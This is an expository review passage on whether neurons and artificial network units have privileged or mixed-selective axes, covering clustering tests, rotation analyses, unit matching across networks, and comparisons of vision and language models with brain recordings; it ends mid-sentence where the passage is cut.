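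Regression avoids this problem by fitting each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. The weights form the neuron's selectivity vector, which is (1, 0) for unit 1 of X and (0.71, 0.71) for unit 1 of Y. With thousands of neurons, researchers can check whether the vectors fall into separate groups.

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, introduced a test for such groups called PAIRS. It summarises each neuron's response as a vector and measures the angles to the vectors of its nearest neighbours. If neurons form groups, these angles are smaller than they would be for random vectors:

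PAIRS index = (median random angle − median observed angle) / median random angle.

"A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making" (Raposo et al., 2014) found no distinct groups of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that were using several senses to make decisions. The population's activity also occupied different dimensions during the decision than during the movement that followed.

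Random vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction are not always a fair comparison. If most neurons respond strongly to one variable, their vectors lie close to one direction without forming separate groups. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) therefore used a modified test, ePAIRS, which draws the random vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the data. They found separate groups of neurons in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in choices.

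The Gaussian comparison resembles a rotation test. A random rotation of a large population replaces each neuron's selectivity vector with a weighted sum of all the neurons' vectors. The rotation preserves the population's geometry, but any groups disappear because these sums are approximately Gaussian. The two tests are nearly equivalent if the neurons' average selectivity is close to zero.

But neurons can form groups without being pure. Suppose a population contains 50 near-copies of each unit of Y. Its selectivity vectors form two tight groups, as they would for copies of the units of X, but every neuron mixes position and colour. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues distinguish mixed selectivity with such groups from mixed selectivity without them in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*.

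### How rarely neurons fall into categories

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test, which covers 13,733 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all trained mice on the same task. The mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. In each block of trials, the image appeared on one side 80% of the time.

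Posani and colleagues fitted each neuron's activity with eight variables: the block, the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice and its outcome, wheel speed, whisking and licking. They then grouped the selectivity vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and calculated a silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups. Because k-means finds groups in any cloud of points, they repeated the procedure on random vectors from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. Some of the apparent groups also appeared in the random data.

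Only the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex had significantly more grouping than the random data. Grouping decreased from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between grouping and position in the hierarchy. A second analysis, based on average firing rates in 16 conditions, gave a correlation of −0.62. When Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from all the ungrouped regions, groups appeared, so much of the specialisation is between regions rather than within them.

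Even in the primary visual cortex, not every group corresponded to a single variable. One group combined the image's side, its contrast and the mouse's choice. In the same data, the dimensionality of population activity increased towards the cognitive regions.

The figure of "three out of 43" needs qualifying, because Posani and colleagues excluded neurons that the variables predicted poorly, then tested only regions with at least 50 neurons left. Weak grouping is also harder to detect in a small sample, so some of the other regions may contain groups that the test missed. Still, the consistent decrease along the hierarchy suggests a real difference between sensory and cognitive areas. *Nature* published a later version in 2026. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, co-author Stefano Fusi says that specialised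 neurons exist but are "the exceptions".

### Why mixed selectivity can be useful

The main argument for mixed selectivity concerns what a downstream neuron can compute if it adds up its inputs with fixed weights and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it should fire for red shapes on the right and blue shapes on the left, but not for the other two combinations. With inputs from X and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, it needs

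*w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ > θ,

*w*₁ − *w*₂ < θ and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ < θ.

Adding the first pair gives θ < 0, and adding the second gives θ > 0, so no weights work. Network Y fails for the same reason, because linear mixing adds no new dimensions. A unit with the response *ab* solves the task.

The limitation worsens with more variables. If a population encodes three binary variables only as weighted sums, as in a rotated or unrotated cube, a linear readout can perfectly separate just 7 of the 35 balanced dichotomies. These are the three variables themselves and four majority votes among them or their opposites. All 35 become separable if the eight conditions occupy seven dimensions, which requires nonlinear mixing.

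In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023) trained mice to navigate towards or away from a visual cue depending on whether it matched one they remembered. Neither cue alone determines the correct choice, so the mice had to combine them. Neurons that encoded mixtures of the two cues emerged as the mice learned the task, and their activity predicted the mice's choices.

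Nonlinear mixing does not always interfere with generalization. In a network with units (*a*, *b*, *εab*), a linear readout can compute every dichotomy of the four inputs if *ε* is above 0. A position classifier trained only on red shapes still classifies blue ones correctly if *ε* is below 1. At *ε* = 1, the four responses are equidistant, and CCGP falls to chance. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar compromise between shattering dimensionality and CCGP in monkeys. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear classifier over all balanced dichotomies. It was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image appeared and about 0.88 afterwards, higher than in simulated populations with the same CCGP but no nonlinear mixing.

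This argument explains why a population benefits from nonlinear responses, but not why its neurons should lack categories. Eight groups of neurons, each responding to one of the eight conditions, would also let a linear readout separate all 35 dichotomies. Posani and colleagues point out that *k* groups of identical neurons can provide at most *k* dimensions, so a few large groups are not enough. Wiring may be another reason for diversity. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the neuroscientist Anne Churchland says that a less structured brain is easier to organise because its axons don't need precise targets.

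### The case for specialised cells

Some researchers who find specialised cells think that the choice of variables in the analysis affects whether neurons look mixed. Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, group neurons once without using any variables and once by the variable each neuron seems to encode. If the two groupings agree, the code is categorical, and the second grouping identifies the variables. A neuron that encodes the value of an option could look mixed in an analysis that includes only the option's size and probability. This possibility is a good objection to selectivity indices but a weaker one to PAIRS and similar tests, because a large group of value neurons would still form a cluster.

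*Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (2022) reports a set of typical response profiles in a frontal motor area that recurred across groups of mice, with similar proportions of neurons in each. Neurons with similar profiles also fluctuated together from trial to trial, even before a trial began, which suggests that they belong to the same subnetworks. Recurrence alone is weaker evidence of distinct populations, because clustering could also produce similar profiles in each group of mice if responses followed the same continuous distribution.

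Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers record neurons. In The Transmitter's article, Liam Paninski, a co-author of the mouse cortex study, argues that single-electrode recordings can miss quieter cells that respond to many things. Differences in species, brain region and task also make results hard to compare. Pure and mixed cells can also occur in the same brain region. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024) found both in the primate prefrontal cortex, including neurons that responded only to number or only to the decision.

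Some conclusions about a circuit may hold whether each neuron encodes one variable or several. In an earlier study of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex, researchers assigned one variable to each neuron and found that different cortical layers represented different variables. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, allowed each neuron to encode several variables and concluded that the organisation of the layers did not depend on the one-variable assumption.

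Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), who come from both traditions, argue in *GAC update* that apparently contradictory findings about category selectivity, mixed selectivity and disentangled coding arise partly because these frameworks lack consistent operational definitions. The measures illustrate this problem, since a population of near-copies of Y's units is abstract by CCGP, fully factorized, and categorical by ePAIRS, yet every neuron in it has mixed selectivity.

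## Vision networks: shared units, rotation and altered training

Researchers can do experiments on artificial vision networks that they cannot do on brains. They can retrain the same network from new random starting weights, record every unit, and change the training to see how this affects the axes.

### Random directions and named concepts

A common way to interpret a unit is to look at the images that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether this works any better for units than for arbitrary directions. In a handwritten-digit network and in AlexNet, a photograph classifier, they searched for the images x with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where φ(x) is a layer's response to x and v is either the axis of one unit or a random direction. The top images shared visible properties for both kinds of direction. In the digit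 network, for example, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations, not in the individual units.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgement by eye with a count. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and scored each unit as follows:

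1. Find the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the region above that threshold.
3. For each concept, take the area where the marked and labelled regions overlap and divide it by the area that at least one of them covers, adding up both areas over the data set.
4. Call the unit a detector of its best concept if this ratio is above 0.04.

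A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for. A ratio of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each overlaps. Still, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less. The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could undo it, leaving every classification unchanged.

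The two-unit example shows how both results can be correct. Unit 1 of network Y responds most to red shapes on the right, and a person would find its top images as coherent as those of unit 1 of network X, which are shapes on the right. If the list of concepts contains "on the right" but not "red and on the right", the overlap ratio for "on the right" is 1 for the unit of X but only 1/2 for the unit of Y, which misses the blue shapes. Szegedy and colleagues also showed examples instead of counting them, so they could easily have missed a large difference.

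Bau and colleagues' result therefore supports the specific claim that the original axes match concepts on a human-made list far better than random axes do. They acknowledge that a unit scores poorly if its concept is missing from the list. If the list included "red and on the right", unit 1 of Y would score 1 too.

### Shared units and shared groups

A match with human concepts does not show that another network would have the same units. Li and colleagues matched units one to one across training runs and also looked for looser correspondences. They predicted each unit from the units of the other network, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, and used clustering to match groups of units. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) summarises their findings as showing that some core units recurred in every network while rarer ones did not, and that much of the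 remaining correspondence was between small groups of units that together carried the same information.

Any rotation test is harder to interpret when units are mixed in small groups. Suppose one network has 100 uncorrelated units with equal variance, and another mixes them in 50 pairs, the way Y mixes the units of X. Each unit then has a correlation of 0.71 with its best match in the other network. After a random rotation of all 100 units, the best match would have a correlation of only about 0.25 on average. The original axes therefore match much better than random ones, even though no unit is the same in both networks.

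### Rotating a network gradually

Khosla and Williams used their soft matching score to test whether separately trained networks share axes:

1. Show the same images to two trained networks and record one layer of each, which gives the matrices X and Y.
2. Draw a random rotation Q, with all rotations equally likely.
3. Compute the fractional powers Q^α = exp(α log Q) for values of α between 0 and 1.
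4. Calculate the soft matching score between XQ^α and Y for each α.

At α = 0, Q^α leaves the network's original axes unchanged, and at α = 1 it replaces them with random ones. In two dimensions, if Q turns the plane by 40 degrees, Q^½ turns it by 20. In more dimensions, a rotation consists of turns in perpendicular planes, and Q^α multiplies each angle by α. The test excludes reflections because gradual rotation cannot produce them.

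If the axes were arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect the highest score at α = 0. When network X is compared with an identical copy and Q is a 45-degree rotation, the score falls from 1 to 0.92 halfway through the rotation and 0.71 at the end.

Khosla and Williams found such a steady fall in early and late convolutional layers of two ResNet20 networks trained from different starting weights to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. The fall also occurred between different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and between networks trained on different data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten). They concluded that the networks arrive at "similar (though obviously not identical) bases".

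Each of the 64 units in AlexNet's first layer applies a small filter to the image, and many of these filters look like edge detectors. When Khosla and Williams mixed the filters with a random rotation, hardly any of the resulting filters did.

The agreement across architectures is good evidence that the axes do not depend on the details of one design. But all these networks were convolutional classifiers of small photographs, so the comparisons do not show which of their shared properties is responsible for the axes.

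### The size of the effect

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, measured the effect in every convolutional layer of four architectures. They trained two copies of each network from different seeds and took each channel's activation at the centre of the image. They then found the best one-to-one matching of the channels and calculated the correlation between matched channels, before and after randomly rotating one copy's activations. Using a randomly chosen position instead of the centre gave nearly the same results.

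They express the difference as a percentage of the rotated score, so they report a "drop" of up to 202%. The last column of the table uses the original score as the denominator instead. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value among the layers.

| Network and training images | Original axes | Rotated axes | Fall after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.69 | 6% to 34% |
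| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.83 | −3% to 26% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.24 to 0.66 | 5% to 39% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 2% to 26% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 9% to 67% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 64% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 18% to 45% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 30% to 47% |

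Rotation lowered the score almost everywhere, so the axes are not arbitrary. But the matched units are far from identical. A unit explains a little over half of its partner's variance at a correlation of 0.75, and about 6% at 0.25.

The rotated scores are also surprisingly high. In ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, the highest score was 0.83 with both the original axes and random ones, probably because a few strong components dominate the activity in some layers. A one-to-one score of 0.8 is therefore not evidence of shared axes by itself, but a score of 0.4 can be good evidence if rotation reduces it to 0.15.

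Procrustes alignment rotates one network's representation to best match another's, which helps show whether low one-to-one scores come from different axes or different features. Kapoor and colleagues found that Procrustes scores were higher than one-to-one scores and nearly as high as those of unrestricted linear maps. Much of the mismatch between units therefore comes from how the axes are oriented, rather than from differences in the information the networks represent. All three scores declined with depth.

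The effect also appears in networks trained without labels. In a pair of ResNet50 networks trained this way on ImageNet images, rotation lowered the average one-to-one score by about 15%.

### Training time and unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues also followed the networks through their first ten epochs (passes through the training images). Two copies reached most of their eventual agreement after one epoch, long before their accuracy stopped rising. The earliest layers agreed well even before training, because they compute something close to a linear function of the image. Kapoor and colleagues infer that the image statistics and the architecture drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does.

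This inference seems too strong. One pass through ImageNet covers about 1.2 million labelled images, so the networks have learned a good deal about the task by the end. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine when within the first epoch the agreement arose. They also tracked it with Procrustes alignment, which ignores rotation, so the experiment does not show when the axes became shared.

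The same limitation applies to their test with unfamiliar images. They showed ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The early layers of two copies of a network agreed as well on these pictures as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers agreed less. Agreement in the later layers was lowest for the pictures the networks classified worst. This shows that the shared geometry of late layers depends on the kind of image, but it doesn't show whether the shared axes do too.

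### The best-matched units

An average over a whole layer could hide large differences between units. Kapoor and colleagues checked for this in their 2026 paper on partial soft matching, a method that leaves out the worst-matching units. They repeated the rotation test on smaller and smaller groups of well-matched units from two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from different seeds. Rotation lowered the score for every group size and in every convolutional layer.

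The comparison is fair because the method chooses the best-matching units again after the rotation. If the high scores came only from selecting pairs that match by chance, the rotated network would score just as high. The result does not show how far the shared axes extend beyond the best pairs. Removing those pairs and rotating only the remaining units could test this.

Kapoor and colleagues also generated the image that most strongly activates each unit. The two networks' images were nearly identical for pairs in the top 10% of matches but showed different patterns for units in the bottom 10%. Some units thus recur almost exactly while others have no real counterpart, which agrees with Li and colleagues' earlier findings.

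### Agreement before and after the nonlinearity

Two networks can have very similar inputs to a nonlinearity but much less similar outputs from it. Thobani and colleagues observed this in their copies of AlexNet, which used the smooth softplus function instead of the ReLU. They recorded each layer immediately before and after the softplus and used ridge regression to predict one copy from another. Before the softplus, the copies were close to linearly related at every layer. After it, the fit was only moderate, especially in the middle layers, but it recovered at the input to the next softplus. A plot of the fit through the network has a sawtooth shape, and Thobani and colleagues call this pattern zippering.

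A rotation can produce such a fall. Suppose *a* and *b* in the two-unit example are independent Gaussian variables. Before a ReLU, regression predicts X perfectly from Y. After a ReLU, the units of Y explain 82% of the variance of one unit of X and 57% of the other, or about 70% on average.

The saw-tooth pattern is therefore evidence that the copies' axes differ. If every unit had an exact partner, applying the same function to both partners would leave them equal, and the fit would not fall. The fall measures the difference only roughly, because a nonlinearity can also magnify small errors in units that match well. The fit can recover at the next layer because that layer's inputs are weighted sums of many units, and different sets of units can produce almost the same sums. According to the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi, exact agreement before two successive nonlinearities would force the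 axes to match, so the copies' agreement must still be some way from exact.

Thobani and colleagues then accounted for the nonlinearity by undoing the softplus in one copy, fitting a linear map from the result to the other copy and applying the softplus again. This predicted the other copy's outputs much better than ordinary regression did. A flexible seven-layer network, trained on responses to a million images, did not do substantially better. A linear map between the softplus inputs therefore captures nearly all the information that one copy's outputs contain about the other's. The moderate fit after the softplus probably does not reflect a large difference in information between the copies.

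### Vision transformers and Rosetta neurons

Kapoor and colleagues found in their 2025 comparison that vision transformers were an exception. They trained several copies of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, and recorded the class token, an extra position that gathers information from the whole image. The copies had similar geometry, but rotation barely changed the one-to-one score at any layer.

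Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the activation function is responsible. ReLU outputs are never negative. If a rotation matrix has a negative entry, an input that activates only the corresponding unit will have a negative value in its rotated representation, which no ReLU could have produced. A rotation without negative entries can only reorder the units, because the columns of a rotation matrix are perpendicular, and two columns of nonnegative numbers are perpendicular only if no row has a nonzero entry in both. Vision transformers instead use GELU, whose outputs can be slightly negative.

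The argument depends on inputs that activate one unit almost alone. It explains why a rotated layer would not be a valid ReLU layer, but not why two networks should learn the same axes. GELU also acts on each unit separately, so it does not treat all directions alike either. Yamins and Nayebi give a better explanation. They predict shared axes in the hidden units of the MLPs, where the GELU acts, but the class token belongs to the residual stream.

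*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* examined exactly these units, in vision transformers with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The study calls two units in different models Rosetta neurons if each has its highest correlation with the other. To compare models with very different training, the researchers generated 50,000 images with one model and showed them to another that had learned to recognise images. They found that the number of Rosetta neurons grows as a power of the total number of neurons *N*:

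number of Rosetta neurons = *cN*^γ, with γ between about 0.5 and 0.7.

If γ is 0.6, going from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons produces about five times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of all neurons falls by about two-thirds. Language models with up to 30 billion parameters followed the same kind of law. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size.

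The researchers explain the law by competition between features. They assume that the feature of rank *r* has an importance proportional to *r*^(−β), with β above 1, and that a network can isolate it in a single unit to a degree *s*ᵣ. The network maximises

Σᵣ *r*^(−β) log(1 + *s*ᵣ), subject to Σᵣ *s*ᵣ ≤ κ*N*,

where κ is a constant. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any, so 1 + *s*ᵣ is proportional to *r*^(−β). This gives

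*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for ranks up to a cutoff *r*₀, and 0 beyond it.

For β = 2, replacing the sum with an integral gives the budget (*r*₀ − 1)² = κ*N*, so quadrupling the number of neurons only about doubles the number of features the network can isolate. In general, the number of isolated features grows as *N*^(1/β), so the observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

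The model also predicts that the isolated features become cleaner as networks grow, while the other units remain mixtures. To test this, the researchers sampled units from OpenCLIP, a family of image models, and asked GPT-5.4 whether each unit's top 20 images showed that it responded to one coherent feature. In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged more of the Rosetta neurons to be coherent, and fewer of the other units. In a language model, one Rosetta neuron identified JavaScript functions in a mixed collection of code with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, while a neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no partner scored 0.09.

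These results fit the prediction about hidden units, but they do not test the effect of rotation. Two units can be each other's closest match without being highly correlated. If network X is compared with a copy rotated by 30 degrees, both units count as Rosetta neurons, although each has a correlation of 0.87 with its partner and each rotated unit mixes position with colour. The selectivity of the Rosetta neurons is more persuasive evidence that their axes are special, because a random mixture of many units would rarely respond to one coherent thing. A direct test would rotate the hidden units of one vision transformer and count the matches again.

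### Training towards or away from a set of axes

Comparing networks after training cannot show whether particular axes help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tried to test this by changing the training. They trained 180 networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, some with the AlexNet architecture and others with a smaller one called MyrtleCNN. An extra term in the training objective rewarded half of the networks for a high soft matching score with one layer of a reference network, and the other half for a low score. Each comparison involved 20 networks.

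After 20 epochs, the networks trained towards the reference were more accurate for every layer tested (*p* < 10⁻⁴ in each case), and the gap was wider for deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that special axes improve performance in networks with nonlinearities such as the ReLU.

The experiment shows that pushing a network away from the reference's responses does more harm than pulling it towards them. The axes may not be the reason, because soft matching also depends on geometry and information. In the two-unit example, rotating X by 45 degrees lowers its score against the original from 1 to 0.71, while replacing the position unit with a unit for an irrelevant factor lowers it to 0.5. The extra term therefore rewards a network more for discarding useful information than for rotating its representation. The classification objective works against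 this, but the conflict could itself reduce accuracy. The conflict would probably be most severe in deep layers, where responses are closely tied to the classes, and that would also explain the wider gap there.

Training towards the reference may help even if its axes don't matter, because the reference network has already learned to classify the photographs and its responses contain hints about the right answers. A better control would be to train some networks towards the reference and others towards a randomly rotated copy of it. Both targets would have the same geometry and the same information, so a difference in accuracy would have to come from the axes. A group trained without the extra term would show whether the original gap comes from help, harm or both.

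Another approach is to change the axes that the nonlinearity favours. George Bird's *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) defines an activation function for this purpose,

σ(x) = Σᵢ tanh(max(0, x · bᵢ)) bᵢ,

where the bᵢ are directions of length 1 that the researcher chooses. If they are the axes of the units, the function acts on each unit separately, as a ReLU does. If they are the two diagonals of a two-unit network, it acts separately on the sum and the difference of the units. Bird presents the function as an experimental tool, not as a practical choice for building networks. It allows a cleaner test of cause than a reference network does, because a researcher can rotate the bᵢ and leave the task, the data and the rest of the architecture as they were. If the learned features turn with the bᵢ, the activation function determines where they lie. If they stay on the axes of the units,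 the cause must be something else, such as the way the optimiser adjusts the weights.

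## Whether brains and networks share axes

The best-known resemblance between single units in brains and in artificial networks is in early vision. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) respond to small striped patches with a particular orientation and stripe width, a property called Gabor-like tuning. Image networks develop similar units in their early layers without being designed to. Yamins and Nayebi cite this as an example of a task's demands shaping units far from the output. Tuning in later stages has no such simple description, so researchers have to test for shared axes statistically.

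### Why linear prediction misses shared axes

Researchers usually compare a network with a brain by linear prediction. They show both the same images, fit each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the network's units, and correlate the predicted and actual responses to new images. In the two-unit example, both networks perfectly predict a voxel that responds only to position, with weights (1, 0) on network X and (0.71, 0.71) on network Y.

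Ridge regression doesn't distinguish the two networks, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for both. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights would distinguish them, because that sum is 1 for X and 1.41 for Y.

Linear prediction is also asymmetric. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* warns against treating predictive accuracy as similarity, because a network's activity may predict brain recordings well even when the recordings predict the network poorly. For example, a network with units for position, colour and a hundred irrelevant factors would predict the position voxel perfectly.

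Very different networks often get similar scores for predicting brain activity. According to the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models seemed equally good at this until researchers used them to synthesise images to control the firing of neurons in monkeys. That test separated the models by how well they could control neurons, but it was not designed to compare their axes.

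### Matching each voxel to one unit

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested the axes directly. An earlier version of the work appeared in 2024, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in 2026. De Varda and colleagues, who adopted the method for language models, describe it as follows:

1. Divide the stimuli into a training set and a test set.
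2. For each voxel, find the single network unit with the highest absolute correlation on the training set.
3. Correlate the voxel with that unit on the test set, reversing the unit's sign if the training correlation was negative, and average over voxels.
4. Repeat the procedure after rotating the network's representation gradually towards random axes.

This is semi-matching, so several voxels may share a unit. A separate test set is needed because the best of many unrelated units can look like a good match by chance. With 1,000 units and 500 images, that unit's correlation would typically be about 0.15. For voxels that carry *a* and *b*, the score is 1 with network X and 0.71 with network Y.

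Khosla and colleagues applied their methods to several types of neural data from different brain systems and to convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. Axes agreed between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. In every case, the axes agreed more than they did after random rotations, which preserve geometry, so shared geometry cannot explain the agreement.

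The original axes were also fairly close to the best any rotation could achieve, at least compared with language models, where de Varda and colleagues found a much larger gap. This is stronger evidence than a drop after random rotation, because even weakly special axes can beat random ones.

Some of the shared axes in high-level visual cortex correspond to selective responses to faces, places and food. These responses could reflect the importance of such things in human life. Srivastava and colleagues object that artificial networks also contain units selective for such categories, although the networks have no need to eat or recognise a friend. The objection is reasonable but incomplete, because human interests can shape the training data through the photographs people choose to take and the way they label them.

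Khosla and colleagues also report that the axes of brains and convolutional networks keep fewer neurons active, reduce the wiring that later stages need, and improve generalization under biologically realistic constraints. The two-unit example illustrates the first two effects. With the biases that keep both codes nonnegative, an average of 1 unit is active per input in X, compared with 1.5 in Y. A later neuron that uses only the position must connect to one unit of X but to both units of Y. After a random rotation of 1,000 units, it would generally have to connect to all of them.

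These advantages could lead evolution or learning to favour such axes, but they do not establish that brains acquired the axes for that reason. The advantages also depend on what later stages compute. If a later neuron had to compute *a*+*b*, Y would need less wiring.

### Three visual streams under two measures

An experiment by Khosla and Williams shows how much the choice of measure can matter. From the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs, they used the scans for 1,000 images that four participants had each seen three times. The scans covered high-level regions of three visual streams. Neuroscientists traditionally associate the ventral stream with recognising objects, and the dorsal and lateral streams with functions such as guiding movement, recognising actions and perceiving social situations.

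All four networks had learned to categorise objects in ImageNet photographs. Two were convolutional (AlexNet and ResNet50), one was a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and one was a hybrid that fed a ResNet50's intermediate output into a transformer. Khosla and Williams compared the second-to-last layer of each network with each stream, once by ridge regression and once by soft matching, which pairs individual units with individual voxels.

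Regression scored all combinations of network and stream similarly. With soft matching, all four networks resembled the ventral stream more than the other two streams, and the convolutional networks resembled it more than the transformers did. Khosla and Williams point out that the closer match with the ventral stream fits the traditional view that this stream handles object recognition, since the networks had learned to recognise objects.

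The agreement is encouraging but does not prove that the networks share the ventral stream's axes, because soft matching also responds to geometry. The experiment did not include rotated copies of the networks to separate the effect of shared axes from that of shared geometry.

The transformers' low scores may have a more technical cause. Soft matching uses signed correlations, so a unit whose responses are exactly opposite to a voxel's has a correlation of −1 with it and counts as the worst possible match. This could affect the transformers more because their output units can be positive or negative, while the corresponding units in AlexNet and ResNet50 come after a ReLU and are never negative. Using absolute correlations, as Khosla and colleagues do in the method above, would show how much this matters.

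### When measures rank models differently

In *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*, Soni and colleagues (2024) found that the ranking of models depends on the similarity measure. A claim that one architecture is more brain-like than another may therefore hold only for the measure used.

A high score on a single measure can also be misleading. Researchers adjusted artificial responses to score as high as possible against neural recordings, and found that the responses did not necessarily encode task information the way the neurons did. The problem was especially severe for CKA. During the adjustment, the artificial responses first reproduced the recordings' highest-variance component. No fixed threshold separated good scores from bad ones across measures and data sets.

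Thobani and colleagues propose using comparisons between animals to set how strictly models should be compared with brains. Their method finds the narrowest class of transformations that still maps one animal's responses accurately onto another's in the same brain area, then uses that class to compare models with the area. If reordering the neurons were enough to align two animals, a model that also needed a rotation would be a worse match. It would be unfair to require a model's axes to match the brain's if two animals themselves differed by a rotation.

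### Language models and the language network

De Varda and colleagues used brain scans of people reading sentences to test 12 language models. The scans came from two experiments, one with usable data from eight participants and 384 sentences, the other with six participants and 243 sentences. Five people took part in both. The analysis covered the language network, a set of frontal and temporal regions that the experimenters had located separately in each person. De Varda and colleagues started with the 1,364 most language-selective voxels and kept the 273 whose responses were most consistent when a sentence was repeated.

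Researchers matched each voxel to one unit of a model's residual stream. They tested the matches on whole passages left out of training, because testing on sentences from the training passages could inflate the scores. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, and the slow blood signal carries over from one sentence to the next.

| | Original axes | Random axes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384-sentence experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 | 17% |
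| 243-sentence experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 | 27% |

The fall occurred in all 12 models in both experiments, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the correlations were tiny even with the original axes, where a voxel's best unit explained only about half a percent of the variance in its responses. This is partly because of noise and partly because most of the information that predicts a voxel is spread over many units. A learned rotation scored higher than the original axes in every model, though the gap was smaller for brain data than for comparisons between models.

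### Face cells and the β-VAE

Voxels pool the activity of many neurons, so single-cell recordings provide a more direct comparison. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Irina Higgins and colleagues (2021) compared the latent dimensions of a β-VAE trained on pictures of faces with neurons in macaque face patches, small regions of the inferotemporal cortex whose neurons respond mainly to faces. They found that the correspondence between single neurons and single dimensions was closer for the β-VAE than for the other models they tried, which included deep classifiers.

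The β-VAE learned without labels, so the correspondence did not come from a list of factors that the experimenters had chosen. The result therefore concerns shared axes as well as readable ones. However, the shared axes may not be the true factors behind faces. As with the two-pixel images, a β-VAE tends to find perpendicular directions that affect the image by different amounts, and the brain could favour the same directions because it sees similar images.

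In an older account of face cells, a single neuron may combine many axes. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* summarises work by Chang and Tsao, who described faces by about 50 dimensions and found that each neuron responds to a face's projection in this space. If the neurons' preferred directions were completely random and all 50 dimensions had equal variance, a neuron's correlation with its closest dimension would be about 0.35 on average, compared with 1 for a neuron devoted to one dimension. A rotated copy of the β-VAE's latent code would therefore be a useful baseline, because it would contain the same information about faces but none of the original axes.

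### Special axes without an output nonlinearity

Khosla and Williams suggest that functions such as the ReLU make the axes special. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, tested the idea on layers that have no nonlinearity at their output. They compared vision transformers and convolutional networks with one participant from the Natural Scenes Dataset:

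1. Predict every voxel from all the units of a layer by regularized regression.
2. Rank the units by the size of their weights over all voxels.
3. Keep the top *p*% of the units, fit a second regression with these alone, and measure its accuracy on new images.
4. Repeat this for different values of *p*, for random rotations of the layer, and for its principal components.

With all the units, the original and rotated layers predict the brain equally well. With only some of them, the original layer does better if the useful information is concentrated in a few units. Robinson and Bonner express this as

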